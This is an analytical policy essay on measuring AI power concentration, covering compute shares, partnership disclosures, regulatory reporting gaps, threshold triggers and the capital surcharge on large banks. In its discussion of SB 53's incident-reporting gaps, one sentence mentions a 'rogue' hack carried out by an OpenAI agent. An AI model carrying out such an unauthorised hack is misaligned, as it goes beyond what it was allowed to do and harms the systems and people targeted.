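The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this figure into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100s, close to the main estimate.

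Anthropic's figure rests largely on a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Anthropic may have cheaper chips or have added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI allows for a larger error, but a regulator would probably not want to base legal duties on a competitor's memo.

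An actor can also use compute without controlling it, meaning without being able to decide what the chips do next. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the model runs on Microsoft's chips, which OpenAI may not be able to switch to research. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, though they could raise it by up to 25%. It does count the equivalent chips for Anthropic, about a tenth of that company's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

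OpenAI's share of world compute is thus close to zero by ownership, 11% by use and perhaps 14% with Microsoft's chips included. The right figure depends on the purpose. Use seems the best guide to which models a lab can train this year, while ownership is a better guide to who can refuse to renew the lab's contracts later. A duty based only on ownership would not apply to OpenAI at all, and one based only on use would not account for much of Microsoft's power over it.

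### Revenue, users, capability and dependence

Revenue shows what customers will pay for and how much compute a company may afford next. It is easy to find for listed companies, but accounting rules can distort comparisons. Until 2026, if a customer spent $100 on a model through a cloud partner, Anthropic recorded $100 of revenue and OpenAI recorded $20, according to Epoch AI. Revenue also does not capture use by people who pay nothing, including anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

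The number of users is a better measure of a company's influence over what people know and believe, but it counts them all equally. OpenAI's roughly one billion users worldwide include both someone who asks for a recipe once a month and someone who consults ChatGPT about every important decision. OpenAI presumably has much more power over the second person. Hours of use, or the share of people with no other source of advice, would be better indicators but harder to obtain.

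A lead in capability is usually expressed in time. For example, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months in early 2026. Leads expressed this way can be compared across years, but measuring them relies on tests of models that outsiders can use.

Dependence on a supplier may be the most informative measure of power, since an actor without an alternative finds it hard to refuse the supplier's demands. A simple indicator is the share of an important input that an actor gets from one source. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100 equivalents, apparently all or mostly for Anthropic's use. That is about 40% of Anthropic's estimated compute, and Anthropic would struggle to replace it if Amazon closed the campus to it.

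But Amazon also depends on Anthropic. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium2, the Amazon-designed chip in that campus, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Anthropic used over half of the Trainium2 chips then deployed. This mutual dependence would not appear in any market share figure for either company, so measuring it requires looking at the two together.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

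*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes to measure AI power entirely through such pairs. For each pair of actors, it describes A's power over B along six dimensions and then does the same for B's power over A. Four of them come from Dahl's account of power, and the other two are costs. For a technology company and a university, the entries might look like this:

| Dimension | Company's power over the university | University's power over the company |
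|---|---|---|
| Bases (resources) | Money, compute, advanced models | Teaching, research, reputation |
| Means (ways of using them) | Hires researchers, funds labs, grants access to models | Trains future staff, reviews papers |
| Scope (what the other side might do) | Change its research topics | Adopt new research priorities |
| Degree (change in the probability of doing it) | Large if the lab has no other funding | Small if the company can set its own agenda |
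| Cost to the actor with influence | A grant that is small for the company | Years of teaching and research |
| Cost to the other side | Independence, or lost funding | Slower work on products |

Anyone building the index would have to resolve an ambiguity in the last row. The paper's text describes what B would lose by complying with A, but its main diagram refers to what B would lose by refusing. A university is easier to influence if it would lose all its compute by refusing, but harder if it would lose its reputation by complying.

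The proposal starts with four groups: academia, government, the technology sector and civil society, which includes the general public as well as campaign groups. Each group has some power over the other three, which makes 12 directed relationships, and assessing each relationship on six dimensions produces 72 entries. Splitting the technology sector into ten companies would show relationships within the sector, such as Amazon's with Anthropic, but would increase the total to 156 relationships and 936 entries.

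The paper recommends choosing the indicators with a version of the Delphi method, a survey of experts in repeated rounds. Organisers would recruit people from all four groups and begin with an open discussion of what the index should capture. Participants would then answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because a campaigner might not want to contradict an executive whose company funds the campaigner's organisation.

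The panel's make-up could still affect the result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts on AI risk. Among those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. A similar panel for a power index would give academics far more say than the companies and officials whose power it would judge. *The AI Power Disparity Index* acknowledges this risk and suggests recruiting from groups that the first search misses.

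The paper came out in September 2025, with a conference version that October. It offers a design without scores, and no scored version seems to have followed by December 2026. It still says that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the sector is gaining power. But its evidence is cheaper hardware, growing private investment and widely available models, which are changes in resources, not in what the sector can get others to do.

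### Weights, comparisons and gaming

One problem with scores is that the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose experts rate a cloud company 9 out of 10 for bases and 4 for means, and a government 5 for bases and 9 for means. With equal weights, the government leads by 7 to 6.5. If bases count for 70%, the company leads by 7.5 to 6.2. Any published index should therefore show how its ranking changes under different weights, and governments should be wary of acting on a result that holds under only one set.

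Adding scores also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on another, even though a degree of zero means no power. Multiplying degree by the other scores would avoid this, but an error in estimating degree would then affect the whole result.

Dahl's doubt about comparing the professor with the police applies here too. The paper leaves the experts to decide which measures are comparable. The safest approach is to call one actor more powerful only if it is at least as strong on every dimension and stronger on at least one. This would often leave two actors unranked, as with the cloud company and the government above, but it wouldn't use an average to hide that each is stronger on different dimensions.

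Companies will also try to change their scores once the scores have consequences. The paper mentions the number of press releases as one indicator of influence over the political agenda, but a company could publish fewer and lobby in private. If the measure were chip ownership, a company could rent chips instead of buying them, or move its chips into a joint venture. Splitting a 20% holding equally among four nominally separate firms would cut its contribution to the HHI from 400 to 100, even if the same person directed all four. Regulators could make this harder by counting compute according to who ultimately controls it, and by using several indicators that are difficult to lower at once.

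An index might have the welcome effect of leading companies to give up some power to improve their scores, provided the indicator tracks that power closely enough. According to the paper, AI developers similarly became more transparent on average after researchers began scoring them on transparency.

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents an AI Pluralism Index, which assesses how far affected people can shape an AI system's objectives, data, safeguards and deployment. Measures of compute and revenue leave this out, but it bears directly on whether people on the weaker side of an arrangement can still contest it.

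The other concerns governments. One of 13 projects funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, will build a risk index of how AI enables power concentration under all types of government, according to the institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The project will also document AI's role in autocratization, a country's shift towards autocracy. It includes mature democracies, which seems wise, since an index limited to existing dictatorships could not give other countries early warning. The institute's description does not yet include results.

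### Secret agreements and unreleased models

The HHI treats actors as independent. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of ways to measure power, points out that it does not capture coalitions or an actor's position in a network. Suppose the owner of 25% of the world's compute secretly agreed with two owners of 11.5% each on whom to supply. For a lab trying to rent chips, the three would act as a single supplier with 48%. Counting them as one would give an HHI of about 2,570, but the published figure would remain 1,150. Even an agreement that didn't cover prices could hold back a lab's rivals, for example by promising that lab the first claim on new capacity.

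A lab's measured lead, revenue and number of users would not reveal a model that it kept for its own research. Compute data might offer a clue. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and a sharp shift towards research without a new model release would be worth asking about. The shift would be weak evidence, because failed experiments also use compute. To find out whether a lab had such a model, a regulator would need the legal power to examine the lab's records and test the model.

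## What must governments be able to see?

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute rests largely on a memo that a competitor wrote for investors. A government with the right legal powers could ask Anthropic for its compute contracts. These would also show how long the capacity is reserved, who else may use it and whether the supplier can end the arrangement early. Outsiders can hardly estimate any of those terms.

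Besides compute contracts, a regulator would want to know which unreleased models a lab uses internally, which deals are exclusive, who has invested in whom and on what terms, and what developers have agreed with governments. Some of this reaches the public through announcements, court testimony and leaks, but companies decide most of what they announce. The main AI laws now in force require disclosures mostly about whether a model is dangerous.

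### What the EU AI Act and SB 53 collect

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest reporting duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts at 10^26 and adds further duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. The Californian duties below come from the law's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

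| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25; technical documentation on request | A basic report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Unreleased models | Little on purely internal use | Large developers send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
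| Incidents | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main audience | The Commission's AI Office | The public, except for incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California makes developers publish information that the EU has them send to regulators, according to the law firm DWT's note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Publication lets journalists and researchers check a company's statements, but a company will reveal more to a regulator that can keep its secrets. Legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock recommend both publication and confidential reporting. Their *Radical Optionality* (2026) says that the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers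 can comply with the AI Act, asks for much more detail than the US state laws.

Governments can learn little about concentration from either law. The EU documentation includes the compute and energy used to train a model, so the AI Office could compare different companies' largest training runs. But one training run uses only part of a lab's total compute. The Commission can also consider a model's reach when deciding whether to classify it as a systemic risk, and presumes that the model has a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. In California, a company's filings show that it has passed the compute and revenue thresholds, but not by how much. Neither law requires developers to routinely report their total compute, cloud contracts, exclusive deals or investors.

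California's internal-use summaries come closest to revealing an unreleased model. They cover only catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A lab that used a private model to double the speed of its research could have little to report if it saw no such risk. Labs may also propose any reasonable reporting schedule.

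The same focus on physical harm leaves gaps in incident reporting. If a rival or a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would generally require a report only if the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. Such a theft could change who holds power without injuring anyone. The law has already missed an important incident, a hack by an OpenAI agent, and state senator Scott Wiener called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

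SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secret government agreement could therefore override a provision that might have exposed it. The maximum fine is $1 million, which OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in about five minutes at their August 2026 rate.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules, and urges the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The same approach could work for power concentration, but legislators would have to ask different questions.

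The US came close to requiring regular reports from AI companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to disclose the location and total computing power of any very large cluster they owned. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports under the order, but abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order. Winter and Bullock estimated that compliance would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. None of the affected AI companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details.

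### The FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships

Where companies have no standing duty to report, a regulator can order particular ones to answer questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, do this without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024, the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Three partnerships among these companies involved more than $20 billion of investment by the FTC's count.

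The FTC demanded the agreements and the documents explaining their strategic purpose. It also asked how the partnerships worked in practice, including who had a say in product releases and what the partners discussed at regular meetings. The companies had to hand over their own analyses of competition and anything they had told other governments about the deals.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found from the answers that the cloud companies had received significant equity in the developers and rights to share in their revenue. Some agreements gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, or possible influence through board seats and rights to be consulted.

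The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, a practice the FTC's staff call "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which must spend $3 billion of it on that company's services. The developer's funding rises by $4 billion and the cloud company's sales by $3 billion, but the developer can spend only $1 billion elsewhere. A regulator who saw only the funding and sales figures would overestimate both the developer's independence and the outside demand for the cloud company's services.

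The cloud companies also had an information advantage, because they could see sensitive data on their partner developers' models, finances and customers. The FTC's staff warned that the companies might use this data to build competing products. Contractual commitments and technical barriers could make it harder for developers to change suppliers. But the developers received discounted compute and access to the cloud companies' customers, so a developer that depended on a cloud company could still gain power over its own rivals.

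The study also shows how slow a one-off inquiry can be. The FTC took a year to publish, and the companies' evidence stopped in September 2024, so the report does not cover Anthropic's 2026 deals with Amazon, Google and xAI. The staff aggregated or anonymised confidential material and did not assess whether any company had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair three days after the report's release, and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported it only in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

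The FTC does not seem to have done a comparable study of AI partnerships since. It used its 6(b) power again in September 2025, but to ask seven companies how companion chatbots affect children. Britain's competition authority opened merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection and into Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, and had closed all three by the time the FTC reported. In March 2025 it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence had not become control. A reporting duty would have required companies to keep supplying information after these cases ended.

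### Merger notices, market studies and people inside

Merger notices let governments see a deal before it closes, but US companies must file them only for certain large acquisitions. An earlier FTC study found that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made 616 transactions over nearly a decade that required no notice. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but did not have to be reported for other reasons, such as an exemption.

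Newer deals don't always look like acquisitions. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired leading staff from an AI start-up and licensed its technology without buying the company. A contract to rent chips generally falls outside merger law, even when it reserves several gigawatts of computing capacity for years.

Market studies have a broader scope. In February 2024, the French competition authority opened an inquiry into generative AI as a whole, including the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a study can reveal a pattern across many small deals that no single merger notice would show, but it still describes the market at only one moment.

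Regulators also need people who can report facts that may never appear in a company's filings. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments.

Suppose an accountant at an AI developer finds a secret promise to give one cloud company first access to every new model. The accountant does not work on safety, and the promise may be legal. California's general whistleblower law might not protect the accountant, because it covers reports of lawbreaking. The EU extended its whistleblower protection to violations of the AI Act in August 2026, but that protection has much the same limitation. Exposing such deals would require a law that protects employees who report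 a hidden concentration of power even when nobody has broken a rule.

Inspectors who work inside a lab could see more than annual auditors can. They might notice that staff had started using a much better model, or that half the company's chips had moved to a secret project. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes a California proposal to embed independent third parties in frontier companies, where they would verify safety frameworks and assess the companies' safety tests.

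For now, California does not require developers to accept an audit. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) notes two new laws on auditors. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), one creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved verifiers, with criteria due in May 2027, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. The order also called for recommendations by mid-November on embedded auditors and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

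### Building capacity before choosing rules

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this sort of capacity now and decide on stricter rules later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid over-regulating in the short term but spend heavily on information, expert staff, model testing and flexible legal powers. The strategy is radical in its budget, because Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance that the money spent on a measure is wasted in return for a 5% chance that it helps.

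A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay gives five assumptions behind the strategy:

1. AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
3. Nobody knows how or when this will happen, or how best to govern it.
4. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
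5. Competent institutions take so long to build that governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear.

The full April 2026 essay leaves out the second assumption, though it still favours the rule of thumb that new technologies usually bring a net benefit. That assumption is also incomplete for concentration of power, because AI could do far more good than harm in total while a few people controlled the technology and received most of the gains. The fifth assumption matters more, since a government that could hire experts and write reporting rules in a month would lose little by waiting.

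The main danger is that building capacity becomes an excuse for delay. A reader of the newsletter AI Frontiers said that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough. With power concentration, that point could come without a visible disaster, and by then the company or official the government needs to restrain may be able to block government action.

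A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a measure is needed. It costs 30 units to introduce, and brings 100 if it is needed and works. If it has a 90% chance of working today, acting now is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 6 units on average. A government that waits a year and finds out whether the measure is needed can avoid the cost when it isn't. If p is the chance that the measure will still work after a year, waiting is worth

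0.4 × (100p − 30).

If p is still 90%, waiting is worth 24 units, four times as much as acting now. At 45%, waiting and acting now are worth the same, and below that acting now is better. If the government learns nothing during the year, it faces the original gamble with worse odds. At p = 70%, for instance, acting a year late is worth −2 units. Waiting is therefore valuable only if the government learns quickly and can still act on what it finds.

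Winter and Bullock's essay suggests a partial solution, which is to write rules that take effect when a specified condition is met. If legislators agreed on the condition in advance, officials could not keep asking for one more study. Legislators would still have to choose the condition well.

Government capacity can also be abused. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. They argue that most information-gathering carries less risk because it doesn't by itself let officials shut down a company. That seems right for safety tests, but it is less reassuring for a detailed list of a company's suppliers and investors, which could show officials where to apply pressure.

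### Who watches the government?

A regulator may be unwilling or unable to investigate the government it belongs to. If a president privately pressed a developer to change its models, an agency under the president's control could not be relied on to find the evidence.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* sought to fund monitors outside government. Longview, which directs charitable donations, accepted applications until July 2026 and expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. For "situation monitoring," monitors would track changes in the relationship between governments and frontier developers, especially pressure and agreements that either side wants to keep secret. They would also track how officials use AI in critical government functions and how developers change their internal policies or their own use of AI.

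The request suggests setting up teams to analyse open sources, or doing legal analysis. Such a team might notice that an agency had quietly rewritten its rules on AI surveillance in the same month that a developer removed a ban on such surveillance from its terms of use. Together, the changes would give journalists and legislators something specific to ask about, though neither would prove that the agency and the developer had made a deal.

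An outside team relying on open sources can't demand to see a contract, and the most important agreements may be classified. The team would also need to publish who funds it, since its funders might have their own interests. Longview's separate proposals on government AI would help with access. They include requiring officials to keep chat logs and records of what AI agents do, with controls on who may read them, and giving legislatures and courts better oversight tools. An inspector could then reconstruct an order given to an AI system even if no human employee had seen it.

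### A workable routine

No government appears to have a complete system for monitoring AI power, but one could build it by combining these precedents. A national competition authority could collect contracts and investments, since it already handles confidential business documents. A technical body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could examine unreleased models. US states would struggle with either job because, as Winter and Bullock note, they generally lack the capacity to handle sensitive reports securely.

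| Information | Who files, and when | Made public | Kept confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned, rented and reserved | Cloud companies and large developers, every quarter | Combined shares and growth rates | Locations, prices and individual contracts |
| Unreleased models in heavy internal use | Large developers, every quarter and when heavy use begins | The approximate lead over public models | Technical details and test results |
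| Exclusive deals and investments | Both parties, within 30 days | The parties, the type of deal and any exclusivity | Prices and technical terms |
| Agreements with governments | The agency and the developer, within 30 days | Existence, purpose and value | Operational details, open to a legislative committee |

Quarterly reports would keep figures reasonably current. At 2025's growth rate, a three-month-old figure for the world's compute would be about 24% too low, compared with 67% for a year-old one. Deals need faster reporting because a single contract can move a large amount of capacity at once.

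If both sides of a deal had to file, it would be harder to hide things. If a cloud company reported that it had reserved 300,000 chips for a developer and the developer reported 200,000, the regulator would know to ask for the contract. Every year or two, the regulator could also send compulsory orders like the FTC's to a few companies, to look for new kinds of deal that the forms don't cover.

If a regulator publishes a total that covers only two companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The regulator could combine more companies or publish with a delay, though the public figures would then be less precise than its own.

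The government body that collects this data would become powerful. In a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, officials could search its files for the supplier whose withdrawal would hurt a developer most. The law should therefore allow the data to be used only for monitoring and enforcing named laws, and require a court order before the police, the military or the intelligence services can use it. The system should also log every time someone opens a file.

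An audit office that answers to the legislature could inspect those logs, check a random sample of filings against the original contracts and publish how many were late or wrong. An outside team of the kind Longview wants to fund could compare the official totals with company accounts, electricity use and satellite images of data centres. If the totals implied far fewer chips than the data centres seemed to hold, the legislature could ask the companies and the regulator to explain the difference.

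## When should a stronger measure begin?

A government can watch a developer's share of the world's compute rise for years without deciding to act, because each quarter's increase looks small. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that monitoring power is not enough without trigger conditions, which set in advance when a government will step in. Without them, policymakers may intervene too early, because they mistake a temporary surge for a lasting change, or too late.

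The trigger for a stronger measure could be a number, such as a market concentration index above a set level, or an observation that a check on one actor's power keeps failing. In the paper's framework, the actors are people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. Each can have economic or physical power, authority that others accept as legitimate, control over information, or influence over how people interpret it. They also check one another. A state can tax a company or cancel its contracts, and the company can lobby the state or run the computers the state depends on. If a ministry wanted to leave its AI supplier but couldn't because the supplier ran the ministry's data systems, a check would have failed even if the supplier's market share had not changed.

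*The Digital Gorilla* sets no thresholds for its triggers, and some, such as unequal power over information, would be very hard to measure. A reasonable compromise is to let evidence of the hard-to-measure ones start an investigation, and to reserve automatic measures for numbers that companies and courts can verify. The paper also proposes letting affected people report checks that are failing. A hundred complaints from start-ups that can't rent chips would justify an investigation but not a penalty.

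### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

OpenAI's growth shows the tradeoff between acting early and acting late. At the end of 2023, a ban on exclusive cloud contracts would have disrupted little, but few people could have known whether OpenAI would still matter three years later. By the end of 2025, the company had 17 times as much compute. The case for a ban was easier to judge by then, but imposing one might have meant undoing contracts for much of that compute.

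Triggers let legislators agree on a measure before anyone knows whom it will bind, though they don't remove the dilemma. A rule for any developer with 25% of the world's compute is easier to pass before such a developer exists and can lobby against it. But the people who write the rule will know less than their successors and may pick the wrong indicator. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For triggers, that means ending the measure when the indicator falls and setting a date by which the legislature must review the numbers.

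### The enforcement pyramid and if-then commitments

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) arranges measures in an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the base, with persuasion. If a company keeps breaking the rules, it gets a warning letter, then a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, and finally loses its licence. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down. Most cases end near the base because companies know the regulator can go to the top.

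A company moves up the pyramid because of how it behaves, so the pyramid alone can't deal with lawful growth. A developer that files every report on time stays at the base whether it has 5% of the world's compute or 50%. The pyramid is still useful for enforcing the duties that apply at each level of power. Even the largest developer should probably get a reminder about a late report before it gets a fine.

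Under an if-then commitment, a stronger measure begins when a specified event occurs. Holden Karnofsky described these commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and delays the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the model. People can agree to such a commitment even if they disagree about whether such a model is coming.

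The same form works for power. For example, if a developer's share of compute passes 14%, its exclusive supply contracts must end. But AI companies wrote many of the existing commitments and can rewrite them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and they worried that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold.

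A legal duty that starts when a model shows a dangerous property also gives developers a reason not to look for that property, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. This problem is smaller for triggers based on compute, because a developer can hardly avoid knowing how many chips it rents.

### Training compute, company size or relative share

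The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model, as a trigger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider it the best available "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, which leaves time for precautions. Cloud companies can check it without seeing how the model works. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold usually gets a weaker model. A high threshold also spares small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 calculations cost about $70 million, ten times as much as one of 10^25.

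Training compute is an imprecise guide to how dangerous a model is. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk, but there are exceptions at every stage. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to trigger mainly notification and testing, with safeguards based on the test results. The surveyed experts disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that they should not be the only test of whether a system poses unacceptable risks. The experts were not asked whether thresholds suit AI at all, so the survey is better evidence on how to design thresholds than on whether to have them.

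A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take a sixteenth as many in three years, or about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. That is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they let more small developers afford to cross it. Regulators therefore can't simply adjust the threshold by a formula.

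Ball and Ramakrishnan give OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, as an early example of a model that such a line would have missed. It beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 calculations to train. Models of this type improve when they get more time to work on an answer, and training compute doesn't include that work. Lawyers could also argue over what counts as training. For example, a developer might leave out failed training runs or the compute it used to generate artificial training data.

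Training compute is a very poor measure of power. Any large developer can cross a training threshold of 10^26 calculations, whether it has 2% of the world's compute or 40%. At their theoretical top speed, the chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform that many calculations in about 16 hours.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law instead covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The largest companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the threshold less often. A company-wide rule can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a spy who steals a valuable algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what duties these developers should have, but describe a range from disclosure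 to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

They accept that their trigger could miss small firms if highly dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop. A fixed dollar amount is also a problem for governing power, because it doesn't show how large a developer is relative to others. OpenAI's expected compute bill for 2026 is $50 billion, 50 times the sample trigger, yet the law would treat it the same as a developer that spent $2 billion. Legislators could add higher thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion, but if the whole industry grew tenfold, a developer could cross all of them without growing relative to its competitors.

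A threshold set as a share of the world's compute adjusts automatically as the total grows. However much compute there is, at most ten developers can each use 10% of it, and at most four can each use 25%. Of the three triggers, share comes closest to tracking power, because it measures one actor's resources against everyone else's. It doesn't track model risk, since a laboratory with 0.1% of the world's compute might train a model that helps people make biological weapons. Calculating a developer's share also requires knowing the world's total compute, which no developer can find in its own accounts.

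| Trigger | Example | Tracks best | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 calculations for one model | Model risk, roughly | Dangerous small models; nearly all differences in power |
| Company size | $1 billion a year on frontier research | A company's resources, and risks from how it is run | Dangerous small firms; whether a company is pulling ahead |
| Relative share | 10% of the world's working compute | Power over rivals, customers and suppliers | Dangerous models from small developers |

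A law can use more than one kind of threshold. The surveyed experts generally wanted different thresholds for different purposes, so a government could base safety testing on training compute or company size, and measures against concentration on share.

### How the surcharge on the largest banks works

Bank regulators already use a progressive measure based largely on share. Each year the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, lists the banks whose failure could do the most damage to the world's financial system. These banks must have extra capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses, and the requirement rises with a bank's importance.

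The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the US version, explains how a bank scores itself in five equally weighted categories: its size, its links to other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its business across borders. For each indicator in these categories, the bank divides its own figure by a world total, then multiplies the result by the indicator's weight and by 10,000. It adds up the results to get its score. A bank with 3% of the total on every indicator scores 300.

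| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Every further 100 points adds another percentage point. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counting for more. If the bank with a score of 300 has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it needs $15 billion of extra capital. If it falls short, it faces limits on bonuses and on payments to shareholders.

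Relative scores don't change if all the large banks double in size together. US banks therefore also calculate a second score, which mostly uses fixed multipliers instead of world totals, and the higher of the two surcharges applies. To keep the second score from rising just because the economy grows, the Federal Reserve has proposed adjusting the multipliers every year for growth and inflation. An AI law could combine share and absolute size in the same way.

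The latest list of global systemically important banks came out on 25 November 2026 and has 29 members, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report. The top group, or "bucket", is empty, and JPMorgan Chase is alone in the one below it. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and Japan's MUFG moved down. The empty top bucket doesn't prove that the surcharge deters growth, since the surcharge is meant to make large banks safer rather than smaller. But a bank close to the top bucket would have good reason to stay out of it.

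The system acts on figures that are two years old. The 2024 list used figures from the end of 2023, and PYMNTS's *FSB Assigns Lower Capital Requirement to Bank of America* (2024) reports that the list's higher requirements took effect in January 2026. That delay may be acceptable for banks, whose shares change gradually, but an AI developer whose share grew by a third each year would increase it by 78% in that time.

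Banks also lower their scores temporarily. Regulators measure many of the indicators only on 31 December, so a bank can cut its business for a few weeks and rebuild it in January. In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a paper for Germany's central bank, Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found that the listed banks cut the relevant business at year-end about twice as much as other banks did, and reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest among banks with high surcharges or scores near the edge of a bucket.

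Banks have other reasons to trim their books in December, so this doesn't prove that the surcharge is responsible. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a working paper from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, compares changes at banks that the rules affect with changes at other banks. It concludes that the rules directly contribute to the trimming. The Financial Services Forum, in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, questions the evidence, but it represents large US banks that have to meet the surcharge. The two studies that found trimming used different methods, so it seems very likely to be real.

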